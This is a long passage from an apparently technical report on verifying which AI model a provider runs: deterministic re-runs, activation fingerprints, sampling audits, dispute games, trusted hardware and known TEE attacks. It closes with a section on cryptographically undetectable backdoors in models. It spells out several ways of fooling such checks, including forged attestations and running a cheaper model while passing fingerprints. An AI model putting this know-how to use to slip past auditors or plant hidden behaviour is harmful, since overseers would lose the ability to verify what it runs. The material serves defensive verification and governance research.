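An auditor who has the weights can check a computation without a cryptographic proof by running the model again and comparing the results. A re-run takes no more GPU time than the original did, far less than even FlashProve needs for a proof, and the auditor can re-run only a sample. But two honest runs of the same model on the same prompt often give different results, so the auditor has to determine whether a mismatch comes from cheating or rounding.

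### Why the same model gives different numbers

Computers store fractions to a fixed number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. A forum post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives the example of 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20, which add up to 0 if the computer adds the first two first and to 0.1 if it adds the last two first.

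A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and different GPU models split them differently. Even on one GPU, the split can depend on how many requests the server is handling together (the batch size). *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, the GPU divides the sum between two processors and gets (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive, each processor already has enough work, so one of them adds all four numbers in order and gets ((a + b) + c) + d. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines as calling this dependence on server load the main reason that hosted models give varying answers.

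The differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two words are almost equally likely. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 prompts through an 8-billion-weight Llama model one at a time, then again alongside other requests. The two answers typically agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference they had almost nothing in common, because each new word depends on the words before it.

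### What exact repetition costs

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, offer modes that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The GPU then can't choose the fastest split for each batch. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's version produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the time for one step of generation rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

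Other methods cause less slowdown. Zhao and colleagues fill every batch to the same size with dummy requests, which cut the step to 32.6 milliseconds. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, replay it in groups of a fixed size, and redo whatever does not match, so most of the slowdown affects the requests that need repeatable answers. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 1.8% on one generation of NVIDIA GPUs with a fixed set of software. These figures cannot be used to rank the methods because the tests used different models and hardware, but an auditor probably need not accept the fourfold slowdown.

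The repeatable modes also do not always give the same results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores that each program gave to every possible next token. Three of the four set-ups they tried matched every time with one Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with a small Gemma model.

An auditor can save time, as DeepProve does, by running the model once over the finished text instead of generating it again token by token. In a test of one of SGLang's repeatable set-ups, the scores from these two procedures matched at only 3 of 384 positions, so an auditor who demanded exact equality would have accused an honest provider.

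Qin and colleagues built a serving program, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that batch size, memory management and the choice between the two procedures do not affect the scores. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it was slower than the ordinary modes. The proof applies to one fixed combination of model, GPU type and software, so the auditor has to use the same combination. Qin and colleagues also point out that a program that always returned zeros would be perfectly repeatable, so the proof does not establish that the scores are right.

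### Judging a provider by its answers alone

Most customers cannot arrange any of this. They see only the text and sometimes the probabilities the model gave certain tokens. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that is enough to catch a provider that serves a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The hardest substitute to detect was a quantized version of the same model, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and computation.

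| Method | Result | How a provider can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognize the model's style | 49–52% correct on quantized models; guessing gets 50% | Quantize the model |
| Ask the model what it is | Often names its family, but not its size or precision | Add a hidden instruction to give another name |
| Compare many answers statistically with the real model's | Some success with large models, little with small ones | Use the substitute for only 20% of requests |
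| Compare benchmark scores | 78.2% for a 70-billion-weight model and 77.8% for its quantized version | Recognize benchmark questions and send them to the real model |
| Compare token probabilities | The clearest signal, though it varies with hardware and software | Stop disclosing the probabilities |

Cruder substitutions are easier to catch. The same kind of classifier had earlier distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80% accuracy. Comparing outputs can also lead to false accusations. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services, set to always choose the most likely word, and none of the answers exactly matched those the researchers generated on their own machines.

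Software tests work best with token probabilities, but Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that four of the 11 providers they surveyed did not disclose any. They concluded that no software test can reliably detect model substitution by a provider determined to hide it, but researchers are still developing such tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates one on 16 models from ten families and tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute. Stronger checks require the provider to supply more than the model's answer.

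### Fingerprints of activations

A running model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, which depend on its weights and on all the tokens it has processed so far. A provider could save them for an auditor to compare with a re-run, but they take up a lot of storage. The last layer of a small Llama model alone produces 8 kilobytes of activations per token. Saving an ordinary hash instead would take less space, but the hash would be useless because a single rounding difference would change it completely.

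*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) solves both problems with a fingerprint that tolerates small errors. Rounding mostly disturbs activations near zero, so the provider keeps only the 128 largest values in the last layer, once every 32 tokens. To avoid storing each value's position as well, the provider finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its 128 coefficients, much as the two numbers in y = 2x + 1 are enough to recover the height of a line at any position. Each fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, so a 1,000-token answer needs about 8 kilobytes.

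The auditor runs the model once over the finished text, finds the 128 largest activations in that run, and compares them with the polynomial's values at the same positions. Computers store each number as digits and an exponent, which sets its rough size. The auditor accepts the fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the digits are close wherever the exponents agree.

In the tests, honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 exponents. At least 67 differed when the provider had secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 when it had used another model. The method accepted every honest run and caught every altered one. Making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking an answer took 81 milliseconds.

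The zero error rate applies only to the kinds of cheating tested. Ong and colleagues found little margin for distinguishing 16-bit arithmetic from 8-bit, which is commonly used to save money, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect. The method also cannot detect a provider that has a small model write the answer, then runs the advertised model over the finished text and takes the fingerprint from that. Processing text in one pass is typically 10 to 100 times cheaper per token than generating it, so the provider still saves most of the cost. The fingerprint is therefore good evidence that the advertised model processed the answer, but not that it generated it. To establish that, an auditor would also need to fix the random numbers in advance and check that the advertised model would have generated each word.

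The auditor needs the model's weights and a suitable GPU. Anyone with that hardware can audit an open model, but if the weights are secret, customers have to trust an auditor the provider has chosen to give access.

### Opening a random path

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check that needs only a commitment to the weights. Each activation is a simple fixed function applied to a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. For example, if those activations are 2 and 5, with weights 3 and −1, the sum must be 1. The verifier checks only a few of these sums.

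1. The provider commits to every activation with a Merkle tree and sends the root along with the answer.
2. The verifier picks one number in the output at random, then one of the activations that fed into it, and continues back to the prompt.
3. The provider opens its commitments to the activations on this path, everything that fed into them, and the weights involved.
4. The verifier recomputes each activation on the path.

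Checking a single random activation would be less effective, because similar models mostly differ in their later layers. A path always includes a late layer and ends at the prompt, which the provider cannot alter.

For a 7-billion-weight Llama model, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, the proof was about 3.4 megabytes, and checking it took about 12 milliseconds. The proof reveals some of the weights, so a provider that wants to keep its model secret would need to add a zero-knowledge layer.

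The test works well against a provider that runs a different model and reports that model's activations. It distinguished the chat version of Llama from its base version on every path, although their weights are very similar. The researchers also tried to forge activations to fit a false answer, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. But these results cover only particular attacks, and a provider could try others.

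In one known attack, which usually succeeds, the provider changes a single activation and computes everything after it correctly, so only one sum in the record is wrong. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including the changed one, so the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of catching it. Whether this kind of check can be made sound against every forgery for language models is still an open problem.

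### How many checks are enough

If a provider falsifies a fraction f of its answers and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance that none of the n is false is (1 − f)^n. The auditor therefore catches at least one false answer with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of answers falsified | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost certain | 29 |
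| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

When the fraction f is small, about 3/f checks are needed, however many answers the provider gives. So 300 checks are as informative about a billion answers as about a million.

The formula assumes that the provider commits to its answers before learning which ones the auditor will check, and that checking a false answer always exposes it. If a check exposes a false answer only with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^n. With 1% of answers false and a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting each, the auditor would need about 1.2 million checks.

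The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If rounding made an honest answer fail one check in 1,000, an honest provider would have a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. The auditor would have to tolerate a few failures, and a dishonest provider could cheat within that allowance. Repeatable computation avoids these false alarms, which justifies its overhead.

Unlike sampling, a SNARK gives assurance about each answer separately. If a proof system has 100 bits of security, a cheat who makes 2^40 attempts has at most about a 2^−60 chance, or roughly one in a quintillion, of getting one false answer accepted. Sampling can show that a provider rarely cheats, but it gives almost no protection to the one customer whose answer an attacker most wants to change, even if the provider commits to all its replies and proves a random 1% of them.

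Penalties can make up for infrequent checks if the provider wants only to make money. Suppose a substitution saves the provider g per answer, the auditor checks a share c of answers, and the provider pays a penalty of P for each false answer found. Cheating loses money on average when cP is greater than g. If the substitution saves one cent and the auditor checks one answer in 1,000, any penalty above $10 is enough. *Towards Verifiable AI* suggests that customers could also pay only for answers that pass a check.

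This works for mass-market substitution, where each false answer is worth very little. If someone would pay $1 million to falsify one loan decision or safety report, the penalty at that rate of checking would have to exceed $1 billion, which few providers could pay. A saboteur or a foreign intelligence service may not care about the money. Auditors need an incentive too, because those paid only for finding cheats will eventually stop looking if the penalties stop everyone from cheating.

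### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose a challenger re-runs a long computation and gets a different result. A judge with little computing power can still find out who is right. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, explain the procedure with a computation of four steps. Here is a version with numbers:

| Step | Provider's result | Challenger's result |
|---|---|---|
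| Start with the agreed input | 3 | 3 |
| Add 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Double | 14 | 14 |
| Subtract 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Square | 100 | 81 |

Each party builds a Merkle tree over its four results and gives the judge the root. The roots differ, so each party reveals the two hashes beneath its root, one for the first two results and one for the last two. The parties' hashes for the first two results match, so they agree up to the second result, 14. They then open the hashes for the last two results and find that the provider's third result is 10 and the other party's is 9. The judge subtracts 5 from 14, gets 9, and rules against the provider without repeating the other steps.

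Each round halves the part of the computation in dispute, so a million steps take about 20 rounds. A party that refuses to open a hash in time loses. According to Akbari Nodehi and colleagues, blockchain services use this method to protect more than $40 billion in assets. They call such systems optimistic because everyone accepts a result unless somebody objects. One honest challenger is enough, however many others are dishonest, but that challenger has to repeat the whole computation. Users may also have to wait several days for a result to become final, so that challengers have time to object.

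The method fails if honest parties get different numbers, because the judge would rule against one of them over a rounding error. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) tried to prevent this for model training. In their setting, a client pays a company to train a model, and an auditor later repeats the run on another type of GPU.

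The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each operation, which removes most of the differences between their results. The exceptions are numbers close to a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way if its own value is also close to the boundary.

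With these records, three types of GPU produced exactly the same weights when training ResNet-50 (an image classifier with 23 million weights) and when fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million weights). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For one step of VGG-11, the image classifier in the Kaizen tests, training and auditing took six seconds. Srivastava and colleagues reported that Kaizen took 22 minutes (15 in later reports).

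Storage is a serious obstacle for larger models. The rounding record for GPT-2 took up about 18 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, a run on 15 trillion tokens would need more than 500 petabytes, even for a model as small as GPT-2. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the recorded choices per step, but nobody knows in advance which ones will be needed.

A dishonest trainer could also choose how to round close cases to influence the model. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the trainer little power. Their better argument is that each choice changes the model very little. In their tests, differences between GPUs affected the final model much less than changing the order of the training data did. They also argue that there are few close cases, but this is weak support, since 20 close cases in one step allow about a million combinations of choices.

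Customers have to trust that at least one auditor is honest and will do the work, and the trainer has to share its data and starting weights with that auditor. For a frontier model, the auditor would need a computing cluster comparable to the trainer's.

### Checking part of a training run

An auditor who cannot repeat a whole training run might repeat parts of it. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed such a method, called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data it used between saves. The auditor loads one set of saved weights, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the result is close to what the developer saved.

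The check has to accept close matches because of rounding, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. Several research groups have since published ways to spoof proof-of-learning by producing a record that passes the check without doing the training it describes. Stricter limits would reject honest developers. Saving the weights more often reduces the permitted error, but Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving GPT-2's weights at every step would take 2.78 gigabytes per step, over 140 times as much as their own rounding records.

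Even if every check were exact, sampling would be a poor way to detect a small change. If a developer adds poisoned data in one step out of a million, an auditor who repeats 1,000 random steps has a 0.1% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to repeat 950,000 steps.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different kind of evidence, which they called proof-of-training-data. Just after a model trains on a piece of text, it temporarily predicts that text slightly better than similar text it has not yet trained on. The developer commits to the training data, their order and a series of saved weights, and the auditor tests whether this improvement appears where the record implies it should. If the developer lists a dataset that it never used, the improvement will be missing.

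Srivastava and colleagues report that this procedure resists several of the known attacks on proof-of-learning. But it applies only to supervised learning, in which the training examples include the right answers, and it depends on the temporary improvement, which may not always occur. It is also better at detecting data the developer listed but did not use than data the developer used but did not list. The auditor cannot test for improvement on text it has never seen. A few hundred secret examples could be enough to plant a backdoor, but they may have too little effect on everything else for the auditor to notice. The auditor also cannot use the record of one training run to detect a second run the developer did not declare.

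## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

Re-running a model to check its output requires the weights, and proving the output cryptographically takes far more GPU time than generating it. Trusted hardware avoids both problems. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner. The processor can also sign a report of the software loaded there, a process called remote attestation. The customer only has to check signatures and hashes, and the model runs at close to normal speed. But the customer has to trust the chip, the companies that made it and, at present, everyone who can physically reach it.

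### One attestation, from the factory to the answer

Suppose a clinic wants a hosted model to summarize patient records. An AI company runs the model on servers it rents from a cloud company, and the clinic wants neither company to read the records. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that no software can read. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. The cloud company can still start and stop the virtual machine, but its software can read only ciphertext.

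1. At the factory, the chipmaker burns a random secret into tiny fuses in the processor and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before handing over control, and the processor adds that hash to a running record. The new record is a hash of the old record and the latest entry together, so later software can add entries but cannot erase any.
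3. The clinic's software sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a new key pair for encryption, and the processor signs a report that contains the record, the firmware version, the random number and a hash of the new public key.
4. The clinic's software follows the certificates up to the chipmaker's own, checks that the chipmaker has not revoked any, and compares the record with the value for software the clinic has approved.
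5. If everything matches, the clinic's software encrypts the patient records with the new public key and sends them.

The AI company can protect its weights in the same way, by releasing the key that decrypts them only to a virtual machine with a valid report.

The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report. The hash of the public key ties the report to one machine. Without the hash, the cloud company could forward a genuine report from a protected machine and collect the records on an unprotected one.

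A valid attestation report shows which software the machine loaded, but that software may leak the data. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that a program that sends everything to an outside server destroys confidentiality without breaking the hardware's encryption. Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with the approved hash.

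### Everyone the clinic trusts

| Who | What the clinic relies on them to do |
|---|---|
| Chip designer | Build isolation and memory encryption without flaws or back doors |
| Factory | Give each chip its own secret and keep no copy |
| Firmware author | Write low-level programs that measure and sign correctly |
| Certificate service | Certify only real chips and revoke stolen keys quickly |
| Publisher of reference values | List the right hashes for approved firmware |
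| Software developer and builder | Produce a program that matches its source code and does not leak |
| Anyone with physical access | Leave the hardware alone |

One chipmaker usually fills or controls the first five rows. Gloria Z finds the keys the hardest part to accept, because anyone who holds a chip's secret or can certify a new one can sign a valid report for any software without having the chip.

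### How GPUs joined the scheme

Early TEEs covered only the main processor, but large language models run on GPUs. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU with confidential computing in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company has published few technical details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the system from experiments, its open-source drivers and NVIDIA's patents.

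The GPU has to be attached to a confidential virtual machine. It derives the key that signs its attestation reports from a secret fused into its chip and measurements of its firmware. The virtual machine verifies a chain of five certificates, uses NVIDIA's online service to check that they are still valid, and compares the GPU's measurements with a list that NVIDIA publishes. The processor and the GPU then establish session keys and encrypt the data that passes between them.

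Gu and colleagues found that although the contents of commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, most of the accompanying information was readable. A hostile host could follow the status of these commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. After the GPU had entered confidential mode, 1,042 of about four million register fields still returned values to the host, and no public document explains what those fields do. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA.

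The H100 also leaves data unencrypted in its own memory, which sits inside the chip package, and on the direct links between GPUs. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

Three groups have measured how much the protection reduces performance. Wang, Waqas and Smith ran two models on a rented H100 (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues had one H100 switch between several models (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025). Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200 (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

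| Test | Tokens or requests processed per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H100, model with 7 billion weights | 15% fewer | Wang and colleagues |
| H100, model with 30 billion weights | 17% fewer | Wang and colleagues |
| H100, switching between models | 31–41% fewer | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| B200, well configured | 1–3% fewer | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, unfavourable software or workload | 30–40% fewer | Asad and Grunseid |
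| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% fewer | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues divide the lost speed by the slower speed, so their two results, 17.7% and 21.1%, are the extra capacity a provider would need to make up the loss. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, which has an interest in low overhead figures, but they also explain what causes the delay. In confidential mode, the GPU calculates as fast as usual, but each instruction from the main processor takes at least 12 microseconds longer to send. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled the whole step into one instruction, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds. The low figures are therefore plausible,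 but only for providers that tune their software.

Even the highest of these overheads is far lower than that of cryptographic proofs or homomorphic encryption, which is why companies that want to offer private AI at scale have chosen TEEs.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that the servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, and that not even Apple's staff can see it during processing. Apple also requires that technology enforce these promises, that administrators have no special access to a running server, that nobody can single out one user's requests, and that outsiders can verify the software.

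The last requirement makes the system unusual. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can download the software for each release, run it on a Mac, send prompts to demonstration models and modify the code. Apple has also published the source code of some components under a restrictive licence, including the code that checks attestations and a filter that limits what the servers can write to their logs. The company pays up to $1 million for a flaw that lets an outsider run code of their choice on a server, and up to $250,000 for one that exposes a user's request.

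Apple records each release of its server software in a public log, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose attested software appears there. If a government ordered Apple to copy one dissident's prompts, Apple could sign a special version of the software, install it on one server and direct that person's requests to it. But the dissident's phone would not send the prompts unless that version was in the log. Apple would therefore have to publish it, where researchers might notice the copying, or tamper with the hardware or the phone. A bad release could still handle many requests before anyone examined it closely.

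Customers still have to take other parts of the system on trust. Researchers study the software on their own Macs, with a simulated security chip, so they cannot tell whether the chips in the data centre behave the same way. In the original system, Apple designed the chips, wrote the firmware and ran the buildings, so it appears in almost every row of the table of trusted parties. Outsiders cannot confirm that it has never certified a key for an unprotected machine. Apple's *SOC 3* (2025) includes a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined Apple's statements about its controls over setting up the servers. The report is useful evidence, but customers have to trust the accountants. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) adds that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only if it uses the system just to run models, not to train them.

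In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, which had previously run only in its own data centres, to Google's (Help Net Security, *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*). The new servers combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the same five requirements. Involving more companies makes the system safer if an attacker would have to corrupt all of them, but if each company protects a different part, a failure at one may be enough to compromise the system.

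WhatsApp and Google announced similar services in 2025, and the start-up Tinfoil sells one to other businesses. According to Gloria Z, they work much like Apple's. The user's app checks an attestation, opens an encrypted channel to the TEE, and relies on public logs or published code to identify the software that the attested hash represents.

The security firm Trail of Bits focused largely on incomplete measurements in its audit of WhatsApp's design. A server can load exactly the approved program and then read a setting that the hash does not cover. If that setting turned on detailed logging, the program would record every message while the attestation remained valid. Tinfoil reduces this risk by including a configuration file in the measurement. A small program runs first, enforces the file's requirements, and checks the GPU's attestation.

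### Three attacks on the memory

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | The server's motherboard | The server's memory slots | The memory slots and the operating system |
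| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, used in newer servers |
| What failed | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory on Intel and AMD servers | The key that signs Intel SGX reports | Keys behind Intel SGX and TDX reports; secrecy of AMD virtual machines |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the Battering RAM attack with colleagues in Birmingham, suggests that maintenance staff or a government surveillance agency could get the necessary access, and that the attack leaves no trace. WireTap took 45 minutes to extract a key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes three minutes for TEE.fail. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for such attacks cost about $170,000, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building it from second-hand parts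 with tweezers and a soldering iron.

None of the attacks breaks AES, the cipher that protects the memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the processors encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an eavesdropper can recognize repeats without decrypting them. When the processor signs a report, it looks up a series of entries in a table, and the random number used for the signature determines which ones. By matching ciphertexts, Chuang and colleagues identified the entries and recovered that number. They could then calculate the private key, as the PlayStation 3 hackers did. The usual defences against timing leaks do not prevent this attack.

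With the key, the researchers could sign reports for any software on any computer. They ran AI workloads without protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The GPU's report was not securely tied to the machine that presented it. The hash of the public key in step 3 is supposed to prevent this weakness.

The chipmakers answered that such attacks are outside what their products claim to stop. Intel (2025) declined to issue a vulnerability number for Battering RAM and WireTap, and took the same position the next day in *TEE.fail* (2025). Newer Intel processors offer an integrity mode that gives some protection against Battering RAM, which manipulates memory addresses, but it does not stop an attacker who only reads memory. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising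 Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory, so a full repair would require new ones.

### Attacks in 2026 that need only software

Chipmakers cannot dismiss every attack as requiring physical access. In 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich presented Fabricked, an attack that does not require it. A malicious cloud host misdirects memory traffic inside an AMD processor while the processor starts. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time, gave the host full access to supposedly protected memory and could forge attestation reports.

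AMD normally repairs such flaws with new firmware, and users then reject reports from older versions. To prevent old firmware from being passed off as new, each AMD processor starts with a secret seed and hashes it repeatedly. In simplified form, firmware version v receives the result of 255 − v hashes and derives its signing key from it. Version 10 receives the result after 245 hashes, and version 11 after 244. Version 11 can compute version 10's value by hashing once more, but version 10 cannot reverse a hash to get version 11's. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore cannot sign as an updated machine.

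Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, got around this on AMD's Milan processors by extracting the seed. They exploited a flaw from 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but had not properly blocked writing to them, and the researchers found two ways to use that write access to recover the seed. They could then forge attestation reports for any firmware version.

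AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That answer seems inadequate. AMD's remedy for the 2021 flaw was to let users recognize updated firmware by its signing key, and an attacker with the seed can produce that key. AMD also cannot fix the flaw on chips it has sold, because it is in permanent memory. A cautious user would have to refuse all reports from Milan processors.

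Another 2026 result, TDXRay, lets a host trace which parts of memory an Intel virtual machine uses. The contents stay encrypted, but the pattern of use can reveal information, because a program that looks up words in a table uses different addresses for different words. AMD classes such leaks as already known and outside its threat model, and leaves it to software developers to avoid them.

### When the owner is the suspect

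Chipmakers exclude physical attackers from their threat models partly because stronger memory encryption is hard to scale. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext. But it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Intel described the resulting limits in 2021, four years before the attacks.

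The exclusion is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers and rogue administrators. The cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect, and an intruder would have to open a server without anyone noticing. But people often credit TEEs with more protection than this. Asad and Grunseid include "someone with physical access" among the parties that can read unprotected data, and write that confidential computing "closes this gap". The chipmakers' own statements contradict this, and a cloud company willing to open its servers could read the clinic's records.

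The problem is much worse when the owner is the party being checked. Suppose an AI company has agreed to run only approved models and proves it with attestations from its own servers. It can practise attacking the hardware on a spare machine for as long as it likes, without having to get past any guards. If the inspector accepts reports from any genuine chip, the company needs to extract the key from only one chip and can then use it to sign as many false reports as it wants.

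Several projects try to establish where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) deals with assurance that a confidential virtual machine runs in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations endorse particular machines. Users could also accept only listed processors in buildings they consider secure. These measures help blockchain networks, some of which let strangers join with a machine at home. They do little when the party being inspected owns the building, because its endorsement is no more reliable than its original promise. An inspector would need independent physical safeguards, such as seals, cameras and unannounced visits.

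### Could anyone audit the chip?

Gloria Z considers using TEEs for this kind of inspection in an essay she wrote as a fellow of the technical governance programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates international limits on AI development. The views are her own and not necessarily MIRI's. She wants governments to be able to enforce rules on AI without reading people's conversations. An AI company would run its models in TEEs, together with approved safety filters, access controls and logging. An inspector would check the attestations and the published code without seeing any prompts. Companies already build most of the necessary parts because customers want privacy, so regulators would not have to make them start from scratch.

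She concludes that the biggest problem is auditing the hardware. Anyone can read open-source software, build it and compare its hash with the attested one, but nobody can do the same with a chip. Inspecting the factory would help the inspector, but everyone else would have to trust the inspector. Under a treaty, a country would be unlikely to rely only on a rival country's chipmakers, which might secretly certify keys for machines that do not exist.

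She discusses three remedies:

- Open chip designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, let outsiders look for flaws and back doors. Some are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks.
- Several parties could each supply a key, so that no single company could forge a report.
- A physically unclonable function derives a chip's secret from tiny accidental variations in its manufacture, so the factory does not have to choose or store one.

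Each has limits. Even if the design is open, the chip in the server may not follow it. Inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips, but they would probably miss a change that affected very few, and a cheater may need to alter only one. A physically unclonable function removes the factory's copy of the secret, but someone must still certify which public keys belong to real chips. Separate keys seem the most promising protection against a dishonest chipmaker, if the parties are independent and each checks the chip before certifying it.

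For an inspector facing a hostile owner, chips that withstand cheap physical attacks seem at least as urgent today as chips that outsiders can audit. Gloria Z expects testing and better designs to reduce physical attacks over time. But Intel had openly documented the weakness behind the 2025 attacks, and it stayed in the products because buyers cared more about large, fast memory. An open design with the same trade-off would have had the same flaw.

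Even with a perfect chip, an attestation covers only one virtual machine, and the owner can start another beside it. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second. The owner could secretly divert 1% of that capacity while every attestation from the approved virtual machines remained valid. The diverted capacity could complete 10^24 operations, a strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days.

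## Limits on finding hidden behaviour in a model

Signatures, proofs and attestations can establish which model a company is running. An auditor also wants to know whether that model would misbehave in situations nobody has tested. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard hardness assumptions, a dishonest developer can build some models whose hidden behaviour no feasible test will find.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision. The company can charge applicants for advice on which small details to alter, such as the last digits of the amount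 requested, to guarantee approval.

Random testing has almost no chance of revealing this kind of hidden behaviour, just as it would miss a very rare bug in a multiplication routine. The theorems also apply to testers who search far more cleverly.

### The detection game

Earlier researchers had often called a backdoor undetectable when existing detection tools missed it. Goldwasser and colleagues replaced this loose usage with a game, much like the one for encryption:

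1. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model honestly. On tails, the referee runs the attacker's procedure, which produces an altered model and a secret key.
2. The referee gives the model to a tester, but not the key or the result of the toss.
3. The tester examines the model and says whether it is honest or altered.

A backdoor is undetectable if no feasible tester can tell a backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. The backdoor must also let someone with the key reverse the model's decision by slightly changing an input. An undetectable backdoor cannot make the model noticeably less accurate, because a tester could measure the difference.

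Whether a tester can find hidden behaviour depends on what the tester is allowed to see. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A white-box tester gets every weight and, in the strictest version, the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that hiding from a white-box tester is strictly harder, since that tester can also run every black-box check.

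### What the 2022 theorems prove

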